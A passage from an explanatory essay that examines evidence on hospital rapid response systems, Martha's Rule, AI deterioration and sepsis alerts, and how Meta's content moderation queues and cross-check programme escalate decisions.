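The best test of these systems so far is MERIT, a trial that Ken Hillman and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2005. They randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce a medical emergency team or to carry on as before. The 12 hospitals with the new team spent four months training staff. For the next six months, the researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care at all 23 hospitals.

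Staff at the hospitals with the new system called for emergency help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 at the other hospitals. But patients did not clearly benefit. Serious events occurred 5.31 times per 1,000 admissions with the new system and 5.86 times without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One explanation is that staff often disobeyed the rule. According to Difonzo, only 30 percent of patients who met the criteria before an unplanned admission to intensive care had a recorded call, so announcing a duty to call did not ensure that staff called. If a prompt call would prevent 30 percent of serious events, but only 30 percent of the patients who need one get it, events would fall by just 9 percent, which is about the difference between the two groups in MERIT. That difference could also have arisen by chance even if the team had no effect, so the figures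 don't show that calling works.

The trial's choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. About four-fifths of the events it counted as failures were unplanned admissions to intensive care. A team that reaches a patient in time will sometimes send them to intensive care, which may be what the patient needs.

The trial was also smaller than it looks. It covered 125,132 patients, but patients in the same hospital share staff and habits, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of patients by the design effect:

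design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

Here M is the average number of patients per hospital, about 5,440 in MERIT, and ICC (the intracluster correlation) measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. Maharaj and colleagues assumed an ICC of 0.02, which gives a design effect of about 110 and makes the trial equivalent to one with 1,140 independent patients. That ICC is probably too high for such rare events. But even with an ICC a tenth as large, the trial would be equivalent to one with about 10,500 independent patients and around 60 serious events in total. A modest benefit would be hard to detect with so few events.

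The comparison hospitals also improved. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial in all the hospitals combined. Doctors everywhere were hearing about emergency teams at the time, and some comparison hospitals were already sending their cardiac arrest teams to patients whose hearts had not stopped. Critics have also said that the four-month introduction was too short to change habits, but Maharaj and colleagues found no link between the length of the introduction and the fall in deaths across the studies they reviewed.

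### What the other studies add

Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies, including MERIT. Among adults, hospitals with a rapid response system had 13 percent fewer deaths and 35 percent fewer cardiac arrests. But 24 of the studies only compared the same hospital before and after it introduced the system. In the adult studies with stronger designs, hospitals with a system had 9 percent fewer deaths and 26 percent fewer cardiac arrests.

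MERIT shows why before-and-after studies are unreliable. If the researchers had followed only the hospitals with the new team, they would probably have seen arrests and deaths fall and credited the team. Hospitals also tend to introduce safety measures after a bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do.

Another weakness of the cardiac arrest figures is that arrests can fall without anyone living longer. About 10 percent of calls to the team ended with a new order not to attempt resuscitation. Such an order can spare a dying patient a brutal and futile procedure. But when the patient dies, staff do not try to restart the heart, and the hospital may not count a cardiac arrest. This may partly explain why arrests fell more than deaths did.

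Other reviewers have found weaker evidence of a benefit. A 2010 meta-analysis found no evidence of fewer deaths among adults. In 2021 Cochrane, which is known for its strict reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of early warning scores and rapid response systems. The update included four randomised trials with more than 450,000 patients, and the reviewers concluded that the systems may make little or no difference to deaths in hospital. They had low confidence in that conclusion, so a small benefit remains possible.

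Even a small benefit could justify the effort. If 20 in 1,000 patients die in hospital (an illustrative figure) and the system prevents 9 percent of those deaths, it saves 1.8 lives per 1,000 patients. Adult wards in Maharaj and colleagues' review called the team about 16 times per 1,000 admissions, so about nine calls would save one life. If the true effect were only a tenth as large, saving a life would take about 90 calls, which many hospitals would still think worthwhile. If there were no effect, the calls would only take skilled staff away from other patients.

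These studies also can't isolate the effect of the duty to call, because hospitals introduced it together with thresholds, training and a specialist team. A hospital that imposed the duty without providing anyone to answer the call would have no reason to expect even these modest results.

### Martha's Rule

Rapid response systems mostly rely on ward staff to call for help, but England has added a way to bypass them. Martha Mills, 13, injured her pancreas in a fall from her bike in 2021. She developed sepsis in hospital, and staff did not act on her family's concern that she was getting worse. A coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

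Under Martha's Rule, which hospitals began to introduce in 2024, staff must ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Staff who think colleagues are not responding to a deteriorating patient can request a review from a different team, and so can patients, relatives and carers. This lets people outside the hospital's hierarchy escalate, and they have often watched the patient for longer than any nurse on shift.

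NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* reports 12,301 calls between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 4,047 helped to identify acute deterioration, and 524 led to transfers to enhanced care that NHS England describes as potentially life-saving. Hospital staff who felt the need to go around the treating team made 1,781 of the calls, and 61 percent of those helped to identify deterioration.

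The number of calls has kept growing. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives 13,481 calls by the end of March, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) puts the total at more than 19,000 by July, including a record 1,678 that month. The scheme's expansion from 147 hospital sites to 221 explains only part of the growth, because monthly calls had already almost tripled, from 248 to 728, before the first new sites joined in August 2025. The health service plans to extend the scheme to all accident and emergency departments by March 2028.

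The March data show who tends to be right:

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 (29%) |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 (20%) |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 (60%) |

Staff were right about twice as often as families, but families identified more than twice as many deteriorating patients because they called so much more. Of the calls that did not identify a deteriorating patient, more than a third raised a different clinical problem, such as a delayed test or a missing medicine, and a similar share concerned poor communication.

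In 81 percent of the deterioration calls where staff had already recorded an early warning score, the score was too low to require escalation. Most of those patients then received a transfer or a change of treatment, which is good evidence that callers notice things the score misses. The 81 percent is not the share of deteriorating patients that scores miss, because patients with high scores usually get a review through the normal route and never appear in these figures. The remaining 19 percent, 439 calls, are more worrying because the score should already have triggered a review. Either staff had not asked for one or the caller was unhappy with the response.

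### Why the calls are not a count of lives saved

The headline of the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England* credited the scheme with "hundreds of lives saved". The published data can't support that claim because they record what staff did after each call but not whether the patient lived.

The category of transfers is also broader than its name suggests. Of the 574 recorded by March 2026, 200 were to intensive care or high-dependency units. Another 203 were referrals to specialists or moves to a specialist ward, and 78 were labelled "other". The rest were moves to specialist centres or other enhanced care. Some of these patients would have died without the transfer, but others would have recovered on the ward, and some died anyway. Many would have been transferred a few hours later without any call, when a doctor next saw them or their score rose.

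To estimate lives saved, researchers would have to compare the death rate after these calls with what it would have been if nobody had called. If the rule saved 200 lives by March 2026, and all of them came from the 574 transfers, the transfers would have had to cut patients' risk of dying by an average of 35 percentage points. That is hard to believe for a group that includes so many specialist referrals. If the 1,930 other changes in treatment also saved lives, the average reduction across both groups would only have to be 8 points, which is possible but unproven.

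The number of calls would also leave out a possible benefit and a possible harm. A doctor who knows that a family can summon another team may listen to them sooner, so nobody needs to call. But busy staff might check a patient less often because they expect relatives to speak up, which would most harm patients who have no visitors.

NHS England releases the figures as management information and, in its *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) pages, warns against comparing them with earlier reports. An independent interim evaluation looked closely at three hospital sites. Patients, families and staff there felt the rule made it easier for their concerns to be heard, but hospitals needed to tell callers more clearly what had happened as a result of their calls. People who were isolated, spoke little English or had cognitive impairments faced barriers to using the rule.

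Overall hospital death rates will probably be of little use to the three-year national evaluation that began in July 2026. English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month, so even 200 lives saved by March 2026 would be fewer than one per 140,000 admissions, far too few to distinguish from ordinary variation. Comparing the first hospitals to adopt the rule with those that joined in August 2025 would also be difficult, because the first group volunteered and may already have been safer. Researchers could learn more by measuring, in both groups of hospitals, how long deteriorating patients waited for treatment and how many survived.

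## What happens when an AI raises the alarm in a hospital?

A nurse who works out a warning score by hand has to take the readings, add up the points and decide whether to call for help. Software can recalculate a patient's risk every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and medical history without anyone having to remember to do it. But it can't examine the patient or start treatment, so staff still have to act on the score.

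Before an AI can raise the alarm, the hospital has to choose a threshold, the score that sets off an alert. It also has to decide who receives the alert, what that person must do, and who may dismiss it.

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health care provider, uses software that raises an alert when a ward patient's estimated chance of dying or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours reaches 8 percent. At that threshold, the software produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49 percent of those who got worse, according to *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020).

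### Who receives the alert

The simplest design alerts a nurse. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013), patients who set off an alert were about nine times as likely to die as those who did not, so the prediction was good. But notifying a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) sent alerts straight to the rapid response team for some patients and hid them for others. About 18 percent of patients in each group went to intensive care. The trial had only 571 patients, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

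Kaiser hides its alerts from ward staff to prevent alarm fatigue. Instead, nurses at a remote site read the patient's chart and contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who has no other patients. That nurse assesses the patient and contacts the physician, who can order urgent treatment, intensive care or palliative care. The remote nurses then check that everyone follows the procedure.

Nineteen Kaiser hospitals adopted this system between 2016 and 2019. Among patients who reached the threshold, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16 percent lower where the system was running, after adjusting for how ill they were. That comes to about three fewer deaths per 1,000 ward patients. But the hospitals did not start in a fully random order, and many of the comparison patients came from earlier years. The researchers also found no clear change in treatment or monitoring that would explain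 the lower death rate. Escobar accepts that a broader change in hospital culture could be responsible.

Ward nurses still have to check false alerts after remote nurses have screened them. Elven Mitchell, the Kaiser nurse in Modesto who estimated that half of the central team's alerts were false, told Scientific American that checking them pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Still, half is a low proportion of false alerts for this kind of system. A patient who just reaches Kaiser's threshold has a 92 percent chance of not deteriorating in the next 12 hours. If Mitchell's estimate is right, the remote nurses are probably filtering out many of the weaker alerts.

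Stanford Hospital alerts a patient's nurse and physician when the patient's score on the Epic Deterioration Index, a program that hundreds of hospitals use, reaches 65 out of 100. The hospital instructs them to confer, and they go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps, but they may decide to change nothing.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients who scored just above the alert threshold of 65 with those who scored just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. Of 9,938 patients, 963 were close enough to the threshold to include in the comparison. For a patient at the threshold, the alert lowered the chance of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points. The margin of error was wide,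 from 0.8 to 20.1 points, and the study found no significant fall in deaths.

A fall in that combined outcome isn't always an improvement. A nurse and physician who have just conferred may treat the patient early enough that the rapid response team isn't needed. They may also wrongly conclude that they have the situation under control, which is a common reason for not calling the team.

Three South Korean hospitals without rapid response teams showed bedside nurses and physicians AI alerts about patients' risk of cardiac arrest, but required no particular response. Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found 21 percent fewer cardiac arrests on the wards and 15 percent fewer deaths after the hospitals introduced the system. The study was only a before-and-after comparison. The time from alert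 to treatment did not fall significantly, although faster treatment is the most obvious way for an alert to save lives. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

None of these studies compared one design with another. Kaiser's design has the most evidence on deaths, but Kaiser could spread the cost of its remote nurses across 21 hospitals, and a single small hospital might not be able to afford them.

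### A score that learns from nurses' worry

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it, and they may respond by taking extra readings, checking the patient in the middle of the night or holding back a scheduled medicine. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) describes how a system called CONCERN detects these actions from the patient's electronic record. Every hour it rates the patient green, yellow or red, and the whole clinical team can see the rating on its patient list.

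*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 74 hospital units to work with or without the icon. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered 60,893 hospital stays, and both groups had the same rules on escalation. Patients in units with the icon had a 36 percent lower risk of death and stayed an average of 6.6 days, compared with 7.2 in the other units. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25 percent more common with the icon. The extra transfers may explain the lower risk of death, though each would have counted as a bad outcome in the Stanford study.

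This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI warning can reduce deaths, but the size of the effect is uncertain. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55 percent with the icon and 0.95 percent without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. Those raw rates probably exaggerate the benefit, because the units without the icon included 12 of the trial's 21 intensive care units, where more patients die. The 36 percent figure does adjust for time in intensive care.

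The trial also counted a death only if the patient had not already had sepsis, a cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer, so more transfers could have left some deaths uncounted. At the comparison group's rates, the group with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra patients transferred had died, their deaths would explain less than half of the 133-death difference.

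A nurse who sees a red icon may learn little from it, because it partly reflects her own behaviour. If she treats it as a second opinion, she counts her own worry twice. The physician can learn more from it, because it reveals a concern that the nurse may not have mentioned. But a nurse on a badly understaffed ward might have no time for extra checks, so her patient's icon could stay green.

Nurses' behaviour seems to add information beyond vital signs. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the records of 63,285 intensive care patients. When a simple score based on vital signs flagged a patient, it was right 12 percent of the time. A model that also used how often nurses recorded observations was right 26 percent of the time and caught slightly more of the patients who died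 or had a cardiac arrest. Wan and colleagues say that staff training and display design may also have contributed to CONCERN's success.

### Why answered alerts look better

Some studies compare patients whose alerts got a response with those whose alerts did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at a South Korean university hospital that used DeepCARS, the same VUNO software as the three smaller hospitals. Of the 2,906 patients who set off an alert, staff reassessed or treated 48.4 percent within 24 hours. In that group, 1.06 percent had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07 percent of the rest.

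The difference could arise even if the responses did nothing. A patient whose heart stops before anyone responds to the alert will usually be counted in the group without a response. Suppose 1,000 patients set off an alert and 20 of them will have a cardiac arrest whatever anyone does, eight of them before staff can react. Staff then respond to a random half of the remaining 992. The 496 patients who get a response have six arrests (1.2 percent) and the other 504 have 14 (2.8 percent), so the response appears to cut the risk by more than half even though it had no effect.

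Other biases are possible. Moving a patient to intensive care counts as a response, and a patient who has left the ward can no longer have a cardiac arrest there. The rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., so alerts may have gone unanswered more often at night, when fewer staff were around to prevent an arrest. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, department and condition on admission, but not for timing. The result also depends on only about 46 arrests, and some of the researchers work for VUNO.

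At another South Korean hospital with the same software, the comparison gave the opposite result. Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, studied 830 patients with high scores. Doctors acted on 489 of them, by consulting a specialist, moving the patient to intensive care or agreeing to forgo life support. Of those 489, 38.2 percent died in hospital, compared with 1.8 percent of the patients the doctors only observed. (The paper's summary gives 34.8 and 9.7 percent, but the gap is large either way.) The doctors acted on the patients who were most likely to die, so the gap does not show that their actions caused the deaths.

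A fairer comparison would group patients by what the hospital planned to do when the alert arrived. For example, a hospital could randomly choose which wards receive alerts, then count every patient on those wards who triggered an alert, including those staff didn't reach in time.

### Sepsis alerts and permission to dismiss them

Epic, which supplies electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. Outside researchers then found that it performed poorly, most prominently in a 2021 validation. One measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a patient with sepsis higher than one without, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced values from 0.47 to 0.83. The model also counted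 antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it could flag patients whose doctors already suspected an infection.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version in all four. But at thresholds set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Those thresholds ranged from 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's threshold. In August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version.

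Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse in Sacramento, doubted a sepsis alert because her patient had leukaemia but, according to Becker's Hospital Review, believed she needed a physician's approval to override it. If her hospital's alert was about as accurate as Epic's second version, at least 74 percent of flagged patients did not have sepsis, so her doubt would probably have been right even if she had not known about the leukaemia.

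That doesn't mean she should have been free to ignore the alert. Untreated sepsis can kill within days, and a blood test usually does little harm, so testing is often sensible even when the chance of sepsis is only 13 percent. Giving Adam Hart's dialysis patient the standard fluids would have been much riskier. Because the right rule depends more on the test or treatment than on the alert, a hospital could reasonably require a physician's approval to skip a test while letting any nurse hold back a risky treatment until a physician has seen the patient.

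### What a high override rate means

Hospital staff do not actively respond to many AI alerts. At Park and colleagues' hospital, 52 percent of alerted patients got no reassessment or extra treatment within 24 hours. In Jang and colleagues' study, doctors chose observation alone for 41 percent of alerted patients. Very few of those patients died, so most of these decisions were probably sound.

There is more research on the simpler alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) point out in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* that doctors often override these too. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers examined 382 drug alerts, of which doctors had overridden 200 and accepted 182. The reviewers judged only 28 of the 382 clinically relevant, so at least 172 of the 200 overridden alerts,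 or 86 percent, were irrelevant. At least 154 of the accepted alerts were irrelevant too, which could be a problem. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so drug alerts in general may be relevant more often.

An override rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts or the staff are at fault. Two wards could each receive 1,000 alerts, 100 of them valid, and override 820. On the first ward, nurses override 810 of the 900 false alarms and 10 of the valid alerts. On the second, they override 82 percent of both kinds, including 82 valid alerts. The alerts are equally bad on both wards, but nurses on the first still distinguish valid alerts from false ones, while those on the second have stopped, as people with alarm fatigue do.

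To distinguish the two, a hospital has to review a sample of both overridden and accepted alerts. Reviewers should judge each alert by what staff could have known at the time, without being told whether staff overrode it. The patient's outcome is a poor guide by itself, because successful treatment can make a sound alert look false. The hospital can then calculate separate override rates for sound and false alerts. If staff override a larger share of sound alerts on shifts with more alerts, fatigue is a likely cause.

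Reviewers should also ask whether staff learned anything new from a well-founded alert. UC Davis, where Beebe works, tried a chest sensor called BioButton that tracked patients' vital signs and sent alerts when they changed. Beebe told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients much sooner than the device flagged them. The hospital dropped it because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

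Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by setting the software not to repeat an alert about the same patient for some hours. Wong and colleagues modelled a gap of eight hours. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting the alert threshold according to the number of alarms staff can handle. This keeps the workload realistic, but a ward with too few nurses would have a higher threshold and more missed cases.

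### Was it the prediction or the response?

A better model can also reduce alerts while catching almost as many deteriorating patients. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays. NEWS, the predecessor of the score that English nurses use, flagged 115,301 stays at its usual threshold for an urgent review and caught 14,055 of the 16,693 patients who deteriorated. An AI model called eCART flagged only 73,761 stays and caught 13,989 of those patients. Edelson works for AgileMD, which sells eCART.

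The Epic index that Stanford uses did worse than NEWS, which doesn't use AI. If Stanford's patients benefited, the conversation between nurse and physician may have mattered more than the quality of the score.

An alert system helps a patient only if it flags them, staff respond in time and the treatment works. Suppose the software flags 49 percent of patients who are getting worse, staff respond promptly to half of the flagged patients, and a prompt response prevents 30 percent of deaths. The 49 percent is Kaiser's figure, and the others in this example are invented. The system then prevents about 7 percent of deaths among patients who are getting worse. Flagging 60 percent of them would increase that to 9 percent, while raising the response rate to 90 percent instead would increase it to 13 percent. A hospital with a poor response rate may therefore gain little from buying a better model.

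Most studies test the score and the response as a package. Separating them requires a comparison that changes one and leaves the other alone:

| What differs between the groups | What stays the same | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether staff see the alert | The score and the response team | The value of alerting staff |
| Which score sets off the alert | The number of alerts and the response | The value of better prediction |
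| What staff must do after an alert | The score, threshold and recipient | The value of the response protocol |

Kollef and colleagues' trial made the first comparison, and a new South Korean trial comes close to the second. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how four hospitals switched from conventional scores to DeepCARS in random order. Each hospital kept its existing response team and set the DeepCARS threshold to produce about as many alerts as before. The results should appear in 2027.

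The trial may be inconclusive. Its planners assumed that 6.7 percent of alerted patients would have a cardiac arrest without the new software and that the software would reduce that rate by 40 percent. In Park and colleagues' study of the same software, only 1.58 percent of alerted patients had an arrest. If the rate is similarly low in the new trial, even a large benefit could be hard to detect.

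Kim and colleagues also mention CoMET, a randomised trial in which displaying an AI risk estimate did not improve patients' outcomes. CONCERN also only displayed an icon, but deaths fell. The different results could come from the predictions, the training or what staff did when they saw the screen. Hospitals that already use the Epic index could test the effect of the staff response fairly cheaply by sending the same alert to every ward but requiring the nurse and physician to confer only on wards chosen at random.

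## How do content moderation queues decide what goes to a higher level?

Online platforms have the hospitals' problem on a much larger scale, because their software flags more posts than people can check. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up a panel of outside experts called the Oversight Board to rule on its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day in 2022. Even if 99 percent of those attempts were correct, Meta would make a million mistakes a day.

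A post can pass through six levels:

1. A classifier, software that sorts posts, scores how likely the post is to break a rule.
2. If the system is nearly certain, it may remove the post automatically. Less certain cases join a queue for people to check, as Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains.
3. A first-line reviewer, often a contractor, applies a standard set of rules.
4. A specialist or policy team considers the context and can make exceptions.
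5. The person who posted or reported the content can appeal.
6. An outside body, such as the Oversight Board, can review the platform's decision.

A post can reach the last level without anyone having looked at it properly. In September 2024 a Facebook user shared an AI-manipulated video in which the retired footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to promote a gambling app, though the sound did not match his lips. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, more than 50 users reported the post, but Meta did not prioritise it for human review. One user appealed, and Meta did not prioritise the appeal either. Meta removed the post only after the Board had chosen the case, by which time the video had more than 600,000 views.

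Meta had already disabled an advertisement based on the same video for breaking its advertising rules, but that did not lead it to check the original post. For a similar reason, the analyst's note about the Minab school never reached commanders.

### What moves a post up the queue

According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), software first sends a post to reviewers who know the language and subject, and the order of review then depends on how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break a rule.

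A simple way to combine likelihood, expected views and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one post is 90 percent likely to be spam and another is 30 percent likely to be a threat of violence. Each will probably get 1,000 more views, and the platform counts a threat as 50 times as harmful as spam. The spam scores 900 and the possible threat scores 15,000, so a reviewer sees the possible threat first even though it is probably not a threat. This order makes sense, but a post in a low-severity category may never reach a reviewer if more urgent ones keep arriving.

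The thresholds matter as much as the order. In an invented example, a classifier flags 40,000 posts a day, and reviewers who never make mistakes can check 20,000, starting with the highest scores. The posts fall into four equal groups:

- Above 95 percent likely to break a rule: 200 of the 10,000 posts are harmless.
- From 85 to 95 percent: 1,000 are harmless.
- From 70 to 85 percent: reviewers have time for all of these under every rule below.
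- From 50 to 70 percent: 4,000 are harmless and 6,000 break a rule.

| Daily rule | Wrongly removed | Violating posts left up | Added to the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove above 85 percent, review the rest | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove above 95 percent, review the rest | 200 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Remove above 95 percent, ignore those below 70 | 200 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Remove above 95 percent, review the rest with half as many reviewers again | 200 | 0 | 0 |

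Raising the removal threshold from 85 to 95 percent spares 1,000 harmless posts a day but leaves 6,000 violating ones up. This is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal is more than six times as bad as leaving a violating post up. The third rule clears the backlog without helping anybody, since the same 6,000 posts stay up and nobody plans to check them. The Board warned Meta not to shorten its queues this way, by having the software select less content.

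### Rules that only specialists can apply

Meta lets only its specialist teams apply the rule against fake personas in scams, so a first-line reviewer could not have removed the Ronaldo video for impersonating a celebrity, even if the video had reached one. Meta told the Board that first-line reviewers in different regions might interpret "fake persona" differently, and that someone has to confirm the celebrity did not really endorse the product.

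The Board replied that many fakes are obvious, and that Meta could give reviewers a list of signs, such as sound that doesn't match the lips. It also thought Meta was probably leaving up a lot of fraud to protect a small number of genuine endorsements. Celebrities who make them usually have other protection, including contacts at the company.

The same arrangement failed during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. A Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa, and the video got more than 700,000 views. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, six users reported it nine times, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. A classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared, but they never rated it because Meta flags more posts than they can handle.

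Only Meta's in-house policy teams can attach a "High Risk AI" label, and nobody had escalated the video to them. They examined it only after the Board had taken the case, and decided too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

Reserving a rule for specialists makes decisions more consistent, but it works only if someone at a lower level recognises the case and can pass it up. The Board asked Meta to build clearer routes from its software and first-line reviewers to the policy teams. That would help with the Haifa video, but for obvious scams it would be quicker to let first-line reviewers act.

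### Cross-check and the users who get more reviews

Some users get specialist review automatically. Under Meta's cross-check programme, if a post by someone on a special list is found to break a rule, it stays up while people review it again. The lists include politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. The programme became widely known in 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published documents from former employee Frances Haugen.

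A regional team reviews the post first. If it agrees that the post breaks a rule, the case goes to a team that can apply every policy and exception. That team may remove the post or consult policy, legal and communications staff. A few cases go on to the company's top leaders. If a reviewer at any stage finds that the post breaks no rule, the process ends and the post stays up.

Every extra review therefore gives a violating post another chance to stay up. If each reviewer wrongly clears 10 percent of violating posts, and their errors are independent, 19 percent will stay up after two extra reviews and 34 percent after four. The extra reviews also serve their purpose of preventing the removal of harmless posts. Meta told the Board that it preferred to leave up too much from these users because of "the perception of censorship".

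Decisions took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Most people who see a post see it soon after it appears, so removing it five days later prevents little harm. In the best-known case, intimate images that the footballer Neymar posted of another person without consent stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

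Since 2021 cross-check has also had a second queue, for posts by any user that software flags as likely moderation mistakes. Posts by listed users stay up until someone makes a decision, but posts in the second queue stay up for only two to four days. If no reviewer has reached them by then, Meta applies the original penalty. Reviewers in that queue found that 70 to 80 percent of the posts they checked broke no rule, so Meta was probably removing many harmless posts just because no one had reviewed them in time.

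Reviewers had to review listed users' posts first, so they worked on the other queue only when they had time left. The Board accepted that extra review can protect important speech, but it found that Meta had designed cross-check mainly around business interests. Business partners and government leaders had a clear way onto the lists, whereas journalists and human rights defenders depended on whether a Meta employee thought of them. Meta could not show that the programme made decisions more accurate.

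Meta has since fixed part of this. The Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report* (2023) says the company cleared the backlog for listed users and cut the time to resolve 90 percent of cases by 96 percent. Meta (2024) says it removes some extremely severe content while a review is pending. Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly or let users apply to join the list, arguing that bad actors would exploit both. Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025) says that in 2025 Meta consulted the Board on extending extra review to more users.

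### What Meta changed in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that its software would search mainly for illegal content and severe violations, and that it would rely more on users' reports for less serious ones. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that the company switched off some error-prone systems, raised the confidence required to remove a post, and in some cases required several layers of review. It also began using large language models for a second opinion before some removals.

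The models also take posts out of the review queue when they are highly confident that no rule applies. This gives reviewers more time for doubtful cases, but no reviewer will see a post that a model wrongly removes from the queue.

Meta has published error figures since then, most recently in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The last column shows what share of Facebook content views were of violent and graphic posts that broke the rules.

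| Period | Mistaken removals | Violent content, share of views |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10 to 20 percent of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| January to March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | About 0.09% |
| April to June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75 percent | Increased |
| July to September 2025 | Under 10 percent on Facebook, under 13 percent on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| April to June 2026 | About 9 percent on Facebook, 8 percent on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

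The American figures look much better than the global ones, perhaps because they measure something different. A platform that removes half as many posts will make about half as many mistakes even if it is no more accurate. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, and that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50 percent drop in mistakes.

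For its global figures, Meta uses precision, the number of correct removals divided by all removals. Precision does not count violating posts that stay up, so a platform that correctly removed one post a year and nothing else would score 100 percent. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of everything people posted. If people posted 100 billion times, 0.1 percent would be 100 million posts.

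Views of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled over the same period. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, so those efforts had a downside. It attributed later increases to changes in how reviewers label samples and to real-world events. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company will start using AI to measure violating content, which makes the newest figures harder to compare with older ones. The report also mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

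Outsiders can't easily check Meta's precision figure. Meta's own staff label the samples behind it, and a third person may break the tie when two disagree, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025). This reduces careless errors, but all three people follow the same company rules and training. The EU requires a yearly outside audit of the largest platforms, but the auditors judge whether a platform obeys EU law, not whether Meta's global precision figure is right.

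An independent check is increasingly needed because AI now makes more of the decisions. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, says language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review in 2025, and that the company wants to pass 90 percent for some kinds of content. Meta says its tests show the models make 13 percent fewer errors than people and catch 10 percent more violations. One insider said the models still remove harmless posts and that the company is moving too fast for proper oversight.

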